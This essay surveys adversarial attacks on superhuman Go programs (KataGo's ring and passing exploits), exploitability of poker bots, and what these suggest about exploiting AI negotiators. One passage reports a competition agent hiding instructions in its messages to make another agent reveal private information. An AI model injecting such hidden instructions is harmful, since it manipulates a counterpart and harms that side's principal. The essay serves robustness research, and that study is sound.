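# Do the blind spots of Go and poker programs predict that AI negotiators can be exploited?

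## The question and the terms it needs

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that is meant to make one particular opponent play badly, whether or not it works against anyone else. The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such a policy against KataGo, at the time the strongest Go program available to the public. The policy won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo much stronger than the best humans, but it loses to amateurs.

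AI systems now bargain for people over prices, bills and supply contracts. Like KataGo, they use deep learning, a broad family of methods in which large neural networks learn from data. If a weak player can beat the best Go program, an unskilled negotiator with the right trick might beat an AI system that normally bargains very well. But Go is a pure contest, whereas a buyer and a seller each want something from the other, and a trick that wins a board game may have no equivalent in a conversation about price. The same question arises with poker, where leading programs lost heavily to a simple counter-strategy.

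### Strategies, equilibria and self-play

In game theory, a strategy specifies a move, or the probability of choosing each of several moves, for every situation a player could face. A best response to a strategy is the strategy that earns the most against it. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by switching alone.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game if the loser of each round gives the winner one point, because whatever one player gains, the other loses. In equilibrium, both players choose each sign a third of the time and earn zero on average, so the value of the game is zero. Now suppose one player plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every round, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, earning 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of a point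 per round on average. The first player's strategy therefore has an exploitability of 1/4. In general, a strategy's exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game is how much less than the value of the game it earns against a worst-case opponent. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

The opponent who always plays paper loses every round to anyone who switches to scissors, so its own exploitability is a full point, four times that of the player it exploits. The Go result is similar. The adversary (the opponent built or chosen to beat a fixed system) defeats the victim (the fixed system under attack), the victim defeats amateurs, and amateurs defeat the adversary. Game theorists call such a cycle non-transitivity, and Wang and colleagues looked for it deliberately. They would have hesitated to call their program an attack if it had just been a better Go player than KataGo. The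 program's losses to amateurs indicate that it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, because Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. A successful adversary gives only a lower bound on how exploitable its victim is. A failed search for an adversary is much weaker evidence, since a better search might still succeed.

The search found a blind spot in KataGo. A blind spot is a class of situations that a generally strong system misjudges badly and that an opponent can bring about on purpose. KataGo overrates the safety of large groups of stones that form a ring. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) point out in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that such groups rarely occur in human games, but a simple plan reliably produces them. They describe the problem as a gap between average-case capability,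 how well a system does in the typical situations of its training, and worst-case robustness, how well it avoids disaster when somebody is trying to cause one.

KataGo learned through self-play, in which a system learns from games against copies of itself. This keeps the opponent at the right difficulty, since the copy improves whenever the learner does. There was also a theoretical reason to expect robust play, because mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, and nobody can exploit an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. That proof doesn't cover self-play as used in practice, which may cycle through strategies without settling in games like rock-paper-scissors. Self-play also covers only the situations that two copies of the same program reach, so some plans may never appear in the training games.

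### Bargaining over a price

Bargaining is usually a general-sum game, one in which both sides can gain or lose together. Suppose a seller would rather keep a used bicycle than sell it for less than $600, and a buyer would rather go without it than pay more than $1,000. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each should accept, because at that point no deal would be just as good. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 600 and the buyer gains 1,000 − *p*. These gains add up to $400 at any price, and this total is called the surplus. If the talks fail, neither side gets any of it.

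A price of 800 splits the surplus evenly, while a price of 950 gives the seller 350 and the buyer 50. Within the range from 600 to 1,000, every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other, as in a zero-sum game. The negotiation as a whole is general-sum because it can end without a deal, which both parties like less than any price inside the range. Other terms can also change the size of the surplus. If home delivery is worth 60 to the buyer and costs the seller 20, adding it raises the surplus from 400 to 440.

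Normally neither side knows the other's limit, and both have reason to hide their own. A seller who learned that the buyer would pay up to 1,000 could refuse anything below 990. *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, describes a hotel booking in which the guest has a private maximum price and the hotel has a private minimum. It warns that a language model left to haggle alone might reveal what it should keep private, agree to a bad price or exceed its authority.

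In the bicycle example, a buyer's agent could fail by paying 1,050, which leaves its user 50 worse off than no deal, or by walking away from an offer of 700, which gives up a gain of 300. A price of 950 is harder to judge than the result of a Go game, which has a clear loser. The buyer still comes out 50 ahead, and the price alone doesn't show whether the agent blundered or met a stubborn seller.

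### AI negotiators in late 2026

An AI negotiator is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that makes and answers offers for a person or organisation. Purchasing departments were early users. By 2023 Walmart had a chatbot from the Californian company Pactum negotiating smaller contracts with suppliers of the equipment it uses, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, and Pactum (2026) now claims more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises as customers. Walmart lets such software agree replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, whereas at the shipping company Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that personal agents in the United States negotiate their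 users' bills with customer service departments; OpenAI offers agents called dots to subscribers on some of its paid plans, and Meta has one called Muse. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* a columnist recounts how Muse offered to phone an internet provider, ask for the retention team and try to get the bill down. Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, reported in November that Muse can now make calls for paying subscribers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, wrote in September that human contractors had placed some of Muse's calls, so not every such call is evidence of what an AI system can do. Language-model agents have also traded real goods with one another in a staff marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger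 AI models cut better deals*.

### The argument for transfer

The case for carrying the lesson of Go over to these systems has four premises.

1. Programs that play Go far better than any human lose to opponents that play it badly.
2. Go favoured robustness: the programs' average play is very strong, an opponent has few legal moves, and the players' interests are strictly opposed.
3. Bargaining lacks these advantages.
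4. AI negotiators share the cause of the Go programs' weakness.

From these it would follow that weak opponents will be able to exploit capable AI negotiators.

The two premises about Go come from the researchers who attacked Go programs. The conclusion and the two premises about bargaining and AI negotiators are a reconstruction that applies those researchers' general remarks about AI to negotiation. Their closest remark to bargaining is a warning from Gleave and colleagues about high-stakes uses such as automated trades, where bad actors have an incentive to look for exploits.

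Adam Gleave argued in a 2023 keynote, *Multi-Agent Vulnerabilities in Superhuman AI*, that if AI systems are robust anywhere, it should be in zero-sum games, where performing well is almost the same as being hard to exploit. The Go experiments also tested two hopes that Gleave described in another talk, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). One was that exploitable weaknesses disappear once a system is strongly superhuman. The other was that they come from quick intuition and thinking ahead would correct them. KataGo thinks ahead by searching through possible continuations before each move. More search made it harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

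Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three ways of repairing the Go programs, and new adversaries beat all three. They had picked Go because it seemed to favor the defender, for the reasons in the second premise. Humans can also easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack, which gave them a clear target to start from. They concluded that if robustness is out of reach in Go, it will likely be even harder to achieve in more open-ended applications. The premise about bargaining is a special case of that conclusion, and how well it holds depends on which of Go's advantages one considers.

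The contrast in average strength is now the most outdated. Wang and colleagues could contrast KataGo, which was far stronger than humans, with language models that in 2023 were still below human level at many tasks. Those models have improved a great deal since. But bargaining has no equivalent of Go's rating ladder, so it is hard to check whether any AI negotiator is as far ahead of people as KataGo is.

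The available moves differ more plainly. A Go player can place a stone or pass, whereas a party to a conversation can write anything, including text that manipulates the model and has nothing to do with the bargain. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents in a competition at MIT hid instructions in its messages to make its counterpart give up private information. But this contrast applies only to negotiators that bargain in free text. In Cognizant's demonstration, the buyer sets a mandate, the seller submits a sealed bid, and ordinary fixed code determines whether a deal is possible, so the opponent's options are much closer to those in a board game.

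Strictly opposed interests also matter because they affect whether a program must give up ordinary strength to become robust. In image recognition, training a network to resist attacks can lower its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no fundamental trade-off of this kind. The trade-off returns in bargaining, where equilibrium play carries no guarantee. Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent always refuses to pay more than 800. No seller can then push it to 950, but if a seller's true limit is 850, there is no deal and a surplus of 150 is lost. Anthropic seems to be facing a version of this problem. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays the Financial Times, the company is considering how its agents should judge the reliability of other AI systems without becoming more and more suspicious.

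The premise about a shared cause is the least secure of the four, because nobody has established the cause. Tseng and colleagues ruled out one candidate, the convolutional networks that all strong Go programs had used, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained a program with a different design, a vision transformer, and the same kind of attack beat it. That left either the self-play style of training or deep learning in general. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so the Go results are little guide to AI negotiators if the cause is self-play, but the negotiators share the weakness if the cause is deep learning. In his slides, Gleave leans towards deep learning as the cause, because almost all deep-learning models, including those for images, audio and language, have adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to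 cause a mistake. He expects later AI systems to be vulnerable as well, though maybe not a superintelligence.

Even without a known cause, the Go results are a reason not to assume that an AI negotiator is hard to exploit just because it bargains well on average. The stronger claim, that weak opponents will exploit capable negotiators, requires the shared cause and a definition of "weak". In Go, a weak player is one that loses to amateurs. The closest equivalent in bargaining would be a party that gets poor terms from ordinary counterparts and excellent terms from the victim. Such an opponent can still be hard to find. Producing KataGo's adversary took a substantial training run and the freedom to query KataGo's network at will. Once the trick was known, though, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, learned it and beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help.

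## How weak programs beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. For any board position, the network gives a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. The search then follows possible continuations, mostly those the network rates highly, and KataGo usually plays the move it has explored the most. The number of positions it examines before a move, called visits, measures how far ahead it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimate that its rating is over 600 points above the best human player's.

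### Training an opponent for one victim

The adversary plays by the normal rules of Go, and its advantage comes from the access the attackers had before the game. They could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, although they did not use its internal numbers (weights). Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. KataGo was also frozen, so it did not learn from its defeats. Companies often release AI systems in this fixed form.

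KataGo trained by playing against itself and learned from both sides' turns. The adversary played against KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

Wang and colleagues also had to change the tree search. In self-play, KataGo's search correctly models the opponent as a copy of KataGo. An adversary using the same search would model KataGo as a copy of the adversary. In the modified search, the adversary chooses its own moves as usual, but whenever the search reaches KataGo's turn, it runs KataGo's network on that position and samples a move from the output. The adversary can then plan around a blunder that KataGo will make and a sensible player would not. This shortcut treats KataGo as if it never searched. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but that multiplies the computation by the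 number of visits KataGo's search makes per move, and the shortcut was good enough for the main results.

The adversary's network starts with random values, so at first it would lose practically every game against a strong KataGo. The researchers therefore started it against weaker versions, which KataGo's developers have published from the whole of its training. The adversary moved on to a stronger version each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, the researchers let KataGo search and raised the number of visits in steps up to 131,072, now requiring 75% wins before each step. The random start also helped by encouraging the adversary to explore odd plans rather than become a slightly better KataGo. The adversary's network is also small, with about 1 million parameters to KataGo's 47 million, by Tseng and colleagues' count.

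### The passing trick

The first adversary's trick depends on how a game of Go ends. A player captures a group of stones, and removes it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Players score points for their stones and for the empty areas those stones surround. At the end, people usually agree which stray stones are bound to be captured and remove them before counting. The computer rules KataGo uses remove such stones only in a few clear-cut cases. Otherwise, an enemy stone inside an area stops that area from counting.

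The adversary secures one corner and leaves stray stones over the rest of the board, most of which KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes as if its win were safe. The adversary also passes, which ends the game, and the corner counts for the adversary while much of KataGo's area counts for nobody. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo passed in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost all 247. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although one more pass would make it lose by about 86.

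KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off the optional settings that make it follow human customs, so it lost the game it was set up to play. A Go player might still dismiss the result as a dispute about scoring, but a better reason to give the trick little weight is that it is easy to stop. It no longer works once KataGo uses 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also added a fixed rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

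### The ring

They ran the attack again on KataGo with the new rule in place, and the second adversary found the ring attack. One game that the team's Go expert analysed shows how it works. The adversary plays badly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passes 90% before the tenth move. At move 20 the adversary starts a small, seemingly doomed group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a closed loop. From move 74 the adversary slowly builds a wall around the loop, trapping it between the wall and the small group inside.

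For more than a hundred moves KataGo could still save the loop, for example by capturing the small group inside. The expert thought even someone with only a few months' experience might find a saving move. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole loop, which is large enough to decide the game. In such games the network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

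KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests that the network overcounts the empty points next to a group that forms a loop. A group is safer the more empty points it has next to it, since the opponent must fill all of them to capture it. The network has to collect this information from along the whole group. On a loop, the information may keep circulating without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point, so the network counts the same points several times and rates the group as very safe. In a test that fits this explanation, the researchers took a position from a real game and changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the loop but left the best moves the same and the score within a point. The evaluations of many KataGo versions changed dramatically.

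The adversary, using 600 visits, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again with the passing rule switched off. It won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. With so few games, the true figure for ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so nobody is likely to use that much search as a defence. The researchers also picked five positions in which KataGo had made its fatal mistake at a million visits and gave it a billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

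Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 14% of the compute Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later gave a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute by the first estimate, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

### A blind spot or a better player?

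The adversaries' games against people are evidence that neither is simply a better player than KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both. The team also put the ring adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and received a rank typical of novices.

The adversary's games against people are an imperfect test because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of a person's. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary is so specialised that it transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo. When they later retrained it to beat a newer version, its win rate against the old one fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

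Weaker play can even protect against the exploit. As the adversary learned to beat later versions of KataGo, it began to lose more often to a very early one. The team's expert reviewed the games and found that the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. The expert concluded that these moves didn't reflect a better understanding of the trap.

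The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the same adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

A person who understands the trick does much better against unfamiliar programs than the adversary did, because a person can adapt the plan to the opponent. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, worked from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program available on the public server, which someone else ran. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional win practically every game against anyone. Other players have since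 used the ring attack against several more programs.

Wang and colleagues point out that someone could therefore find an attack on an open program and use it against a closed one. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since its release in 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited the ring.

### An attack on a copy of AlphaZero

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) had worked on the same problem with a different program in *Approximate Exploitability*. They observed that once one player's strategy is fixed, a two-player game becomes a problem for a single learner, which can treat the opponent as part of the environment and learn a best response by trial and error. As in the KataGo attack, their learner used the victim's own network to predict the victim's moves during search.

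In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, the learned opponents found between 86% and more than 99% of the victim's true exploitability.

The program attacked in Go was a replica of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by self-play. KataGo's training largely follows AlphaZero's method. According to Wang and colleagues, the learned opponent won 90% of its games when the replica did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Nobody had tested the replica against people, so they estimated its strength at 800 visits indirectly. Their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly better than any human. The KataGo result is therefore stronger evidence about superhuman programs, but the AlphaZero result shows that KataGo's vulnerability is not peculiar to one developer's code.

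Timbers and colleagues also explain why a win rate alone is a poor measure of weakness. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is, by the formal definition, as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a worst-case opponent beats both every time, even though the first program is better at chess. They suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs to exploit the program. By that measure, the ring weakness is much less serious than always resigning, but far more serious than KataGo's strength against people would suggest.

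### Three attempts at a repair

Tseng and colleagues asked whether a Go program could deliberately be made robust, so that it doesn't make blunders a human would easily avoid and can't be reliably beaten by an adversary trained with little compute. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defence that stops only earlier attacks is of little use against someone who keeps looking for new ones.

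Wu had already begun the first defence in December 2022, when KataGo started about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The defence worked against the original adversary, which won none of 400 games against the May 2023 version of KataGo with search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired versions, it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

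Tseng and colleagues then attacked versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions for longer. They found two attacks on the December 2023 version, another ring attack and a new one called the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a place where it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attack's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. After a further 293 GPU-days of training, an adversary that makes a larger, longer ring won 75% of its games against the May version.

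For the second defence, the researchers trained the 2022 KataGo network over nine rounds. In each round, the network first learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved network. While the network was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary, a far larger share than in Wu's training. With 256 visits, it quickly reached the point where it won over 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on. But it still lost to the ninth adversary and to two adversaries that had not taken part in the rounds, though these two mostly failed once the network searched more deeply.

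For the third defence, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Its size and short training made it weaker than KataGo. But it reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, where the researchers estimate the transformer is superhuman.

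The table gives the results that Tseng and colleagues report, including those from the earlier work. The last column compares the total computing power behind the adversary with the total behind the victim.

| Victim | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at ten million | 10% |
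| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained ring | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | retrained ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence with new positions | larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Network after nine rounds | ninth adversary's ring | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
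| Network after nine rounds | ring with many capturable stones | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Network after nine rounds | ring after several opening passes | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer, January 2024 | retrained ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The 467% figure is high mostly because the transformer had little training and the adversary kept so much of its training from the attack on KataGo, so it is weaker evidence of a successful defense than it seems. Adapting that adversary took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

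The defences did have some effect. Most of the win rates are below the 97% that the original attack reached, and the two attacks that beat the nine-round network most often at 512 visits almost stopped working at 4,096. But it is unclear how much of this is real robustness. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so an attack that has stalled might still succeed with more training.

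Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about eighteen times as much. Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. The defender's main problem is finding the next attack before someone else does. The nine-round network also became somewhat worse at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it came from, with 4,096 visits each, but it is still far stronger than any human.

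### Why the ring keeps coming back

The transformer's defeat counts against Wu's suspicion that convolutional networks learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid this mistake, but theirs misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where it had a smaller area to assess. With more training, the transformer became stronger but also more vulnerable to the original adversary.

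They name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself can learn to judge whether groups are safe in a way that works in nearly all its games but fails badly on rings. The copy misjudges rings in the same way, so neither side learns to build a ring to exploit the other's mistake.

Self-play probably isn't the whole explanation. If KataGo's only problem were that it had rarely seen rings, showing it rings should have solved most of it. By May 2024 KataGo had been training on ring positions for well over a year, and the nine-round network had played many games against adversaries that build them. Both learned to handle the rings they had seen and then lost to slightly different ones. The variants are practically the same to a human, who could almost certainly beat them all after learning to beat one. The networks seem to learn particular rings without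 learning the general idea of a ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore call for more varied training and for defences that generalise better from the attacks seen in training.

They also mention a 2024 program that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. It was more robust on a set of ring positions than a similar convolutional network, but was still vulnerable. This program learned from recorded games rather than its own self-play, but self-play could still be the cause of its weakness. If the recorded games came from programs that had learned by self-play, it could have inherited their blind spot.

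All the victims in the table date from 2022 to 2024. In May 2024 KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack, so these win rates may not hold for KataGo in 2026. The experiments are better evidence of how defences fared over two years of repairs. Each defence stopped the attacks it was built for, but a new adversary then succeeded with less computing power than was used to train the defended program, not counting the training that the transformer's adversary had inherited.

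Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend attacking strong programs in other games. Both teams also suggest training methods that might do better than ordinary self-play. Some train a program against a varied population of opponents. Others aim more directly at a Nash equilibrium. These include the method behind a strong program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, and counterfactual regret minimisation, which has produced poker programs that beat professionals. Neither team tested whether any of these methods would remove a Go program's weakness to the ring.

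## How poker programs were exploited and what made later ones harder to exploit

Poker programs that did well in competition also lost heavily to an opponent built to beat them. Unlike with Go programs, researchers know what caused the weakness, and later poker programs that avoid this cause have been much harder to exploit.

Most of this work concerns heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. In each hand, one player must make a bet called the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. A player with no bet to match can also check (bet nothing). If nobody folds, the player who can make the best five-card hand wins the pot. "No-limit" means players can bet any amount up to all they have, which is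 usually 200 big blinds at the start of a hand.

Researchers measure results in big blinds per hand, and professionals consider 0.05 a sizable margin. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 0.75 on average, because the forced bet alternates between 1 and 0.5.

### Solving a smaller game

With so many possible bets, the game has over 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, making it comparable in size to Go. The leading programs of 2013 to 2016 therefore solved a much smaller, abstract version of it. They grouped private hands with similar strength and similar chances of improving, and they allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fixed fractions of the pot (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*).

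The programs then used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) to approximate an equilibrium of the abstract game. CFR plays the game against itself many times. At each decision, it tracks each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy CFR was using. It then chooses actions with high regret more often. The average of all the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium.

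To play a real hand, the program has to translate it into the abstract game. It finds the group that contains its cards, replaces the opponent's bet with the most similar one in the abstract game, and looks up how often to take each action.

Grouping the cards loses information because the program plays every hand in a group the same way, even when the best play differs. Translating bets also causes errors. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, gives the example of a bet of 12,000 chips when the closest bets in the abstract game are 10,000 and 15,000. Suppose the pot held 10,000 chips before the bet. Calling costs 12,000 and makes a pot of 34,000, so if there is no more betting, a call is profitable when the chance of winning is above 35.3%. A program that treats the bet as 10,000 would call with anything over 33.3%, and one that treats it as 15,000 would need more than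 37.5%. An opponent can look for the bets that make these errors most expensive.

### Local best response

In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs beat one another by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Nobody could calculate exactly how exploitable these programs were, so Lisý and Bowling developed local best response (LBR), a simple method for finding a lower bound on a program's exploitability.

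LBR needs access to the victim's strategy, meaning how often the victim would take each action with any private cards. There are 1,326 possible pairs of cards, and LBR starts by treating every pair the victim could hold as equally likely. After each of the victim's actions, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hand by how often the victim takes that action with it, then rescaling the results to add up to one. For example, suppose the victim is equally likely to have a strong or weak hand, and bets 90% of the time with the strong hand and 30% with the weak one. After a bet, the products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the strong hand now has a probability of 75%.

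LBR then works out the value of each action it could take, assuming that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. Folding is worth zero. If the pot is *P*, calling costs *c*, and LBR wins with probability *w*, then calling is worth *wP* − (1 − *w*)*c*. For a raise of *a*, let *f* be the probability that the victim folds and *v* LBR's chance of winning if it doesn't. The raise is worth

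*fP* + (1 − *f*)[*v*(*P* + *a*) − (1 − *v*)(*c* + *a*)].

Suppose the pot is 100, there is no bet to match and LBR has a 50% chance of winning. Checking is worth 50. If a bet of 100 makes the victim fold half the time, and LBR beats the remaining hands 40% of the time, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100) = 60. LBR therefore bets 100 unless another bet size is worth more.

LBR's average winnings against a victim give the lower bound. The table shows Lisý and Bowling's results in big blinds per hand. In the last two columns, LBR only checks or calls until the third round.

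| Victim | LBR can only fold or call | LBR can also bet the pot or everything | LBR can also use 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 4.04 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 3.85 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot, second in 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| Act1, third in 2016 | 0.41 | 2.60 | 3.30 |
| Program without card groups | −0.42 | −0.54 | 2.40 |

All four competition programs lost more than 3 big blinds per hand, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. They lost even when LBR never bet. The 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not tested because its developers could not support the test in time, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too.

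The competition results had given little indication of this. Slumbot beat Act1 when they played each other, but LBR won less from Act1. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) had already calculated the worst-case performance of more than three dozen strategies for a simpler form of poker and found that a better worst case did not always mean better tournament results. Timbers and colleagues give a more extreme example from Leduc poker, a small game. A program trained with a standard learning method was slightly more exploitable than one that chose its actions at random, but a near-equilibrium opponent won only 30% of the maximum that could be won from the trained program.

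Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the competition programs' losses to card grouping. The programs' abstract games almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets, so those bets needed no translation, yet LBR won between 2.60 and 4.04 using them. Translation can also cause losses. The program without card groups allowed only those two bet sizes, and LBR lost to it when limited to the same bets but won 2.40 with others. Schmid blames translation for the competition programs' weakness too, but this is hard to reconcile with how much they lost when they had little or nothing to translate.

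Poker is weaker evidence than Go that programs far better than any human can lose to weak opponents. Programs of this type were still worse than expert humans. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that one of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 0.091 big blinds per hand in 2015. LBR also isn't weak in the way KataGo's adversary is, because it works out a new strategy from each victim's exact probabilities. The professionals, who couldn't see Claudico's probabilities, won by a margin that was large by human standards but tiny compared with LBR's winnings against similar programs. An ordinary opponent may therefore be able to win only a small part of what a program could lose in the worst case.

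### Cepheus

In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet. The two-player version has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, which is few enough to solve the game without grouping cards or leaving out bets. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) did this with a faster version of CFR in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* and called the program Cepheus. The computation took more than 900 processor-years, and they had to compress 262 terabytes of data to under 11.

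They could also calculate Cepheus's exploitability exactly, using a method from Johanson and colleagues. Going through the game one position at a time would take ten years, even at three billion positions per second. Johanson's method is faster because it goes through only the public cards and bets, and evaluates all the private hands together. This works because Cepheus has no access to its opponent's cards, so the probabilities of its own hands and actions are the same whatever the opponent holds.

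Bowling and colleagues call a game "essentially solved" if a lifetime of play isn't enough to tell the strategy apart from a perfect one. They imagine a worst-case opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. One hand's result has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard error of 5/√61,000,000, or about 0.00064. Multiplying by 1.64 for 95% confidence gives a threshold of roughly 0.001 big blinds per hand. According to the encyclopedia article *Cepheus (poker bot)*, a perfect opponent would win 0.000986 big blinds per hand from Cepheus, just below the threshold.

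### DeepStack

No-limit hold'em is far too large for this approach. DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues built for it, works out a new strategy each time it has to act, starting from the actual cards and bets. It usually looks ahead to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate what each private hand would be worth after that. It considers only a few bet sizes for its own next move, but it doesn't have to translate the opponent's bets.

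Solving part of a hand separately can make a program exploitable. Schmid explains this with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the second player assumes that the first has chosen each sign a third of the time. Every reply then earns zero on average, so "always rock" looks as good as any other strategy, but the first player can beat it by switching to paper. To avoid this, DeepStack keeps an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to earn with each private hand. Each new strategy has to hold the opponent within those limits, so the opponent can't gain by changing how it plays earlier in the hand.

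DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 0.49 big blinds per hand. Eleven professionals completed all 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of those eleven by a statistically significant margin. The program that played these hands considered only a few bet sizes, so the researchers' proof that the method can get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium doesn't cover it. The evidence that this version is hard to exploit is therefore that LBR lost to it in all four of the main test settings, by between 0.38 and 0.78 big blinds per hand.

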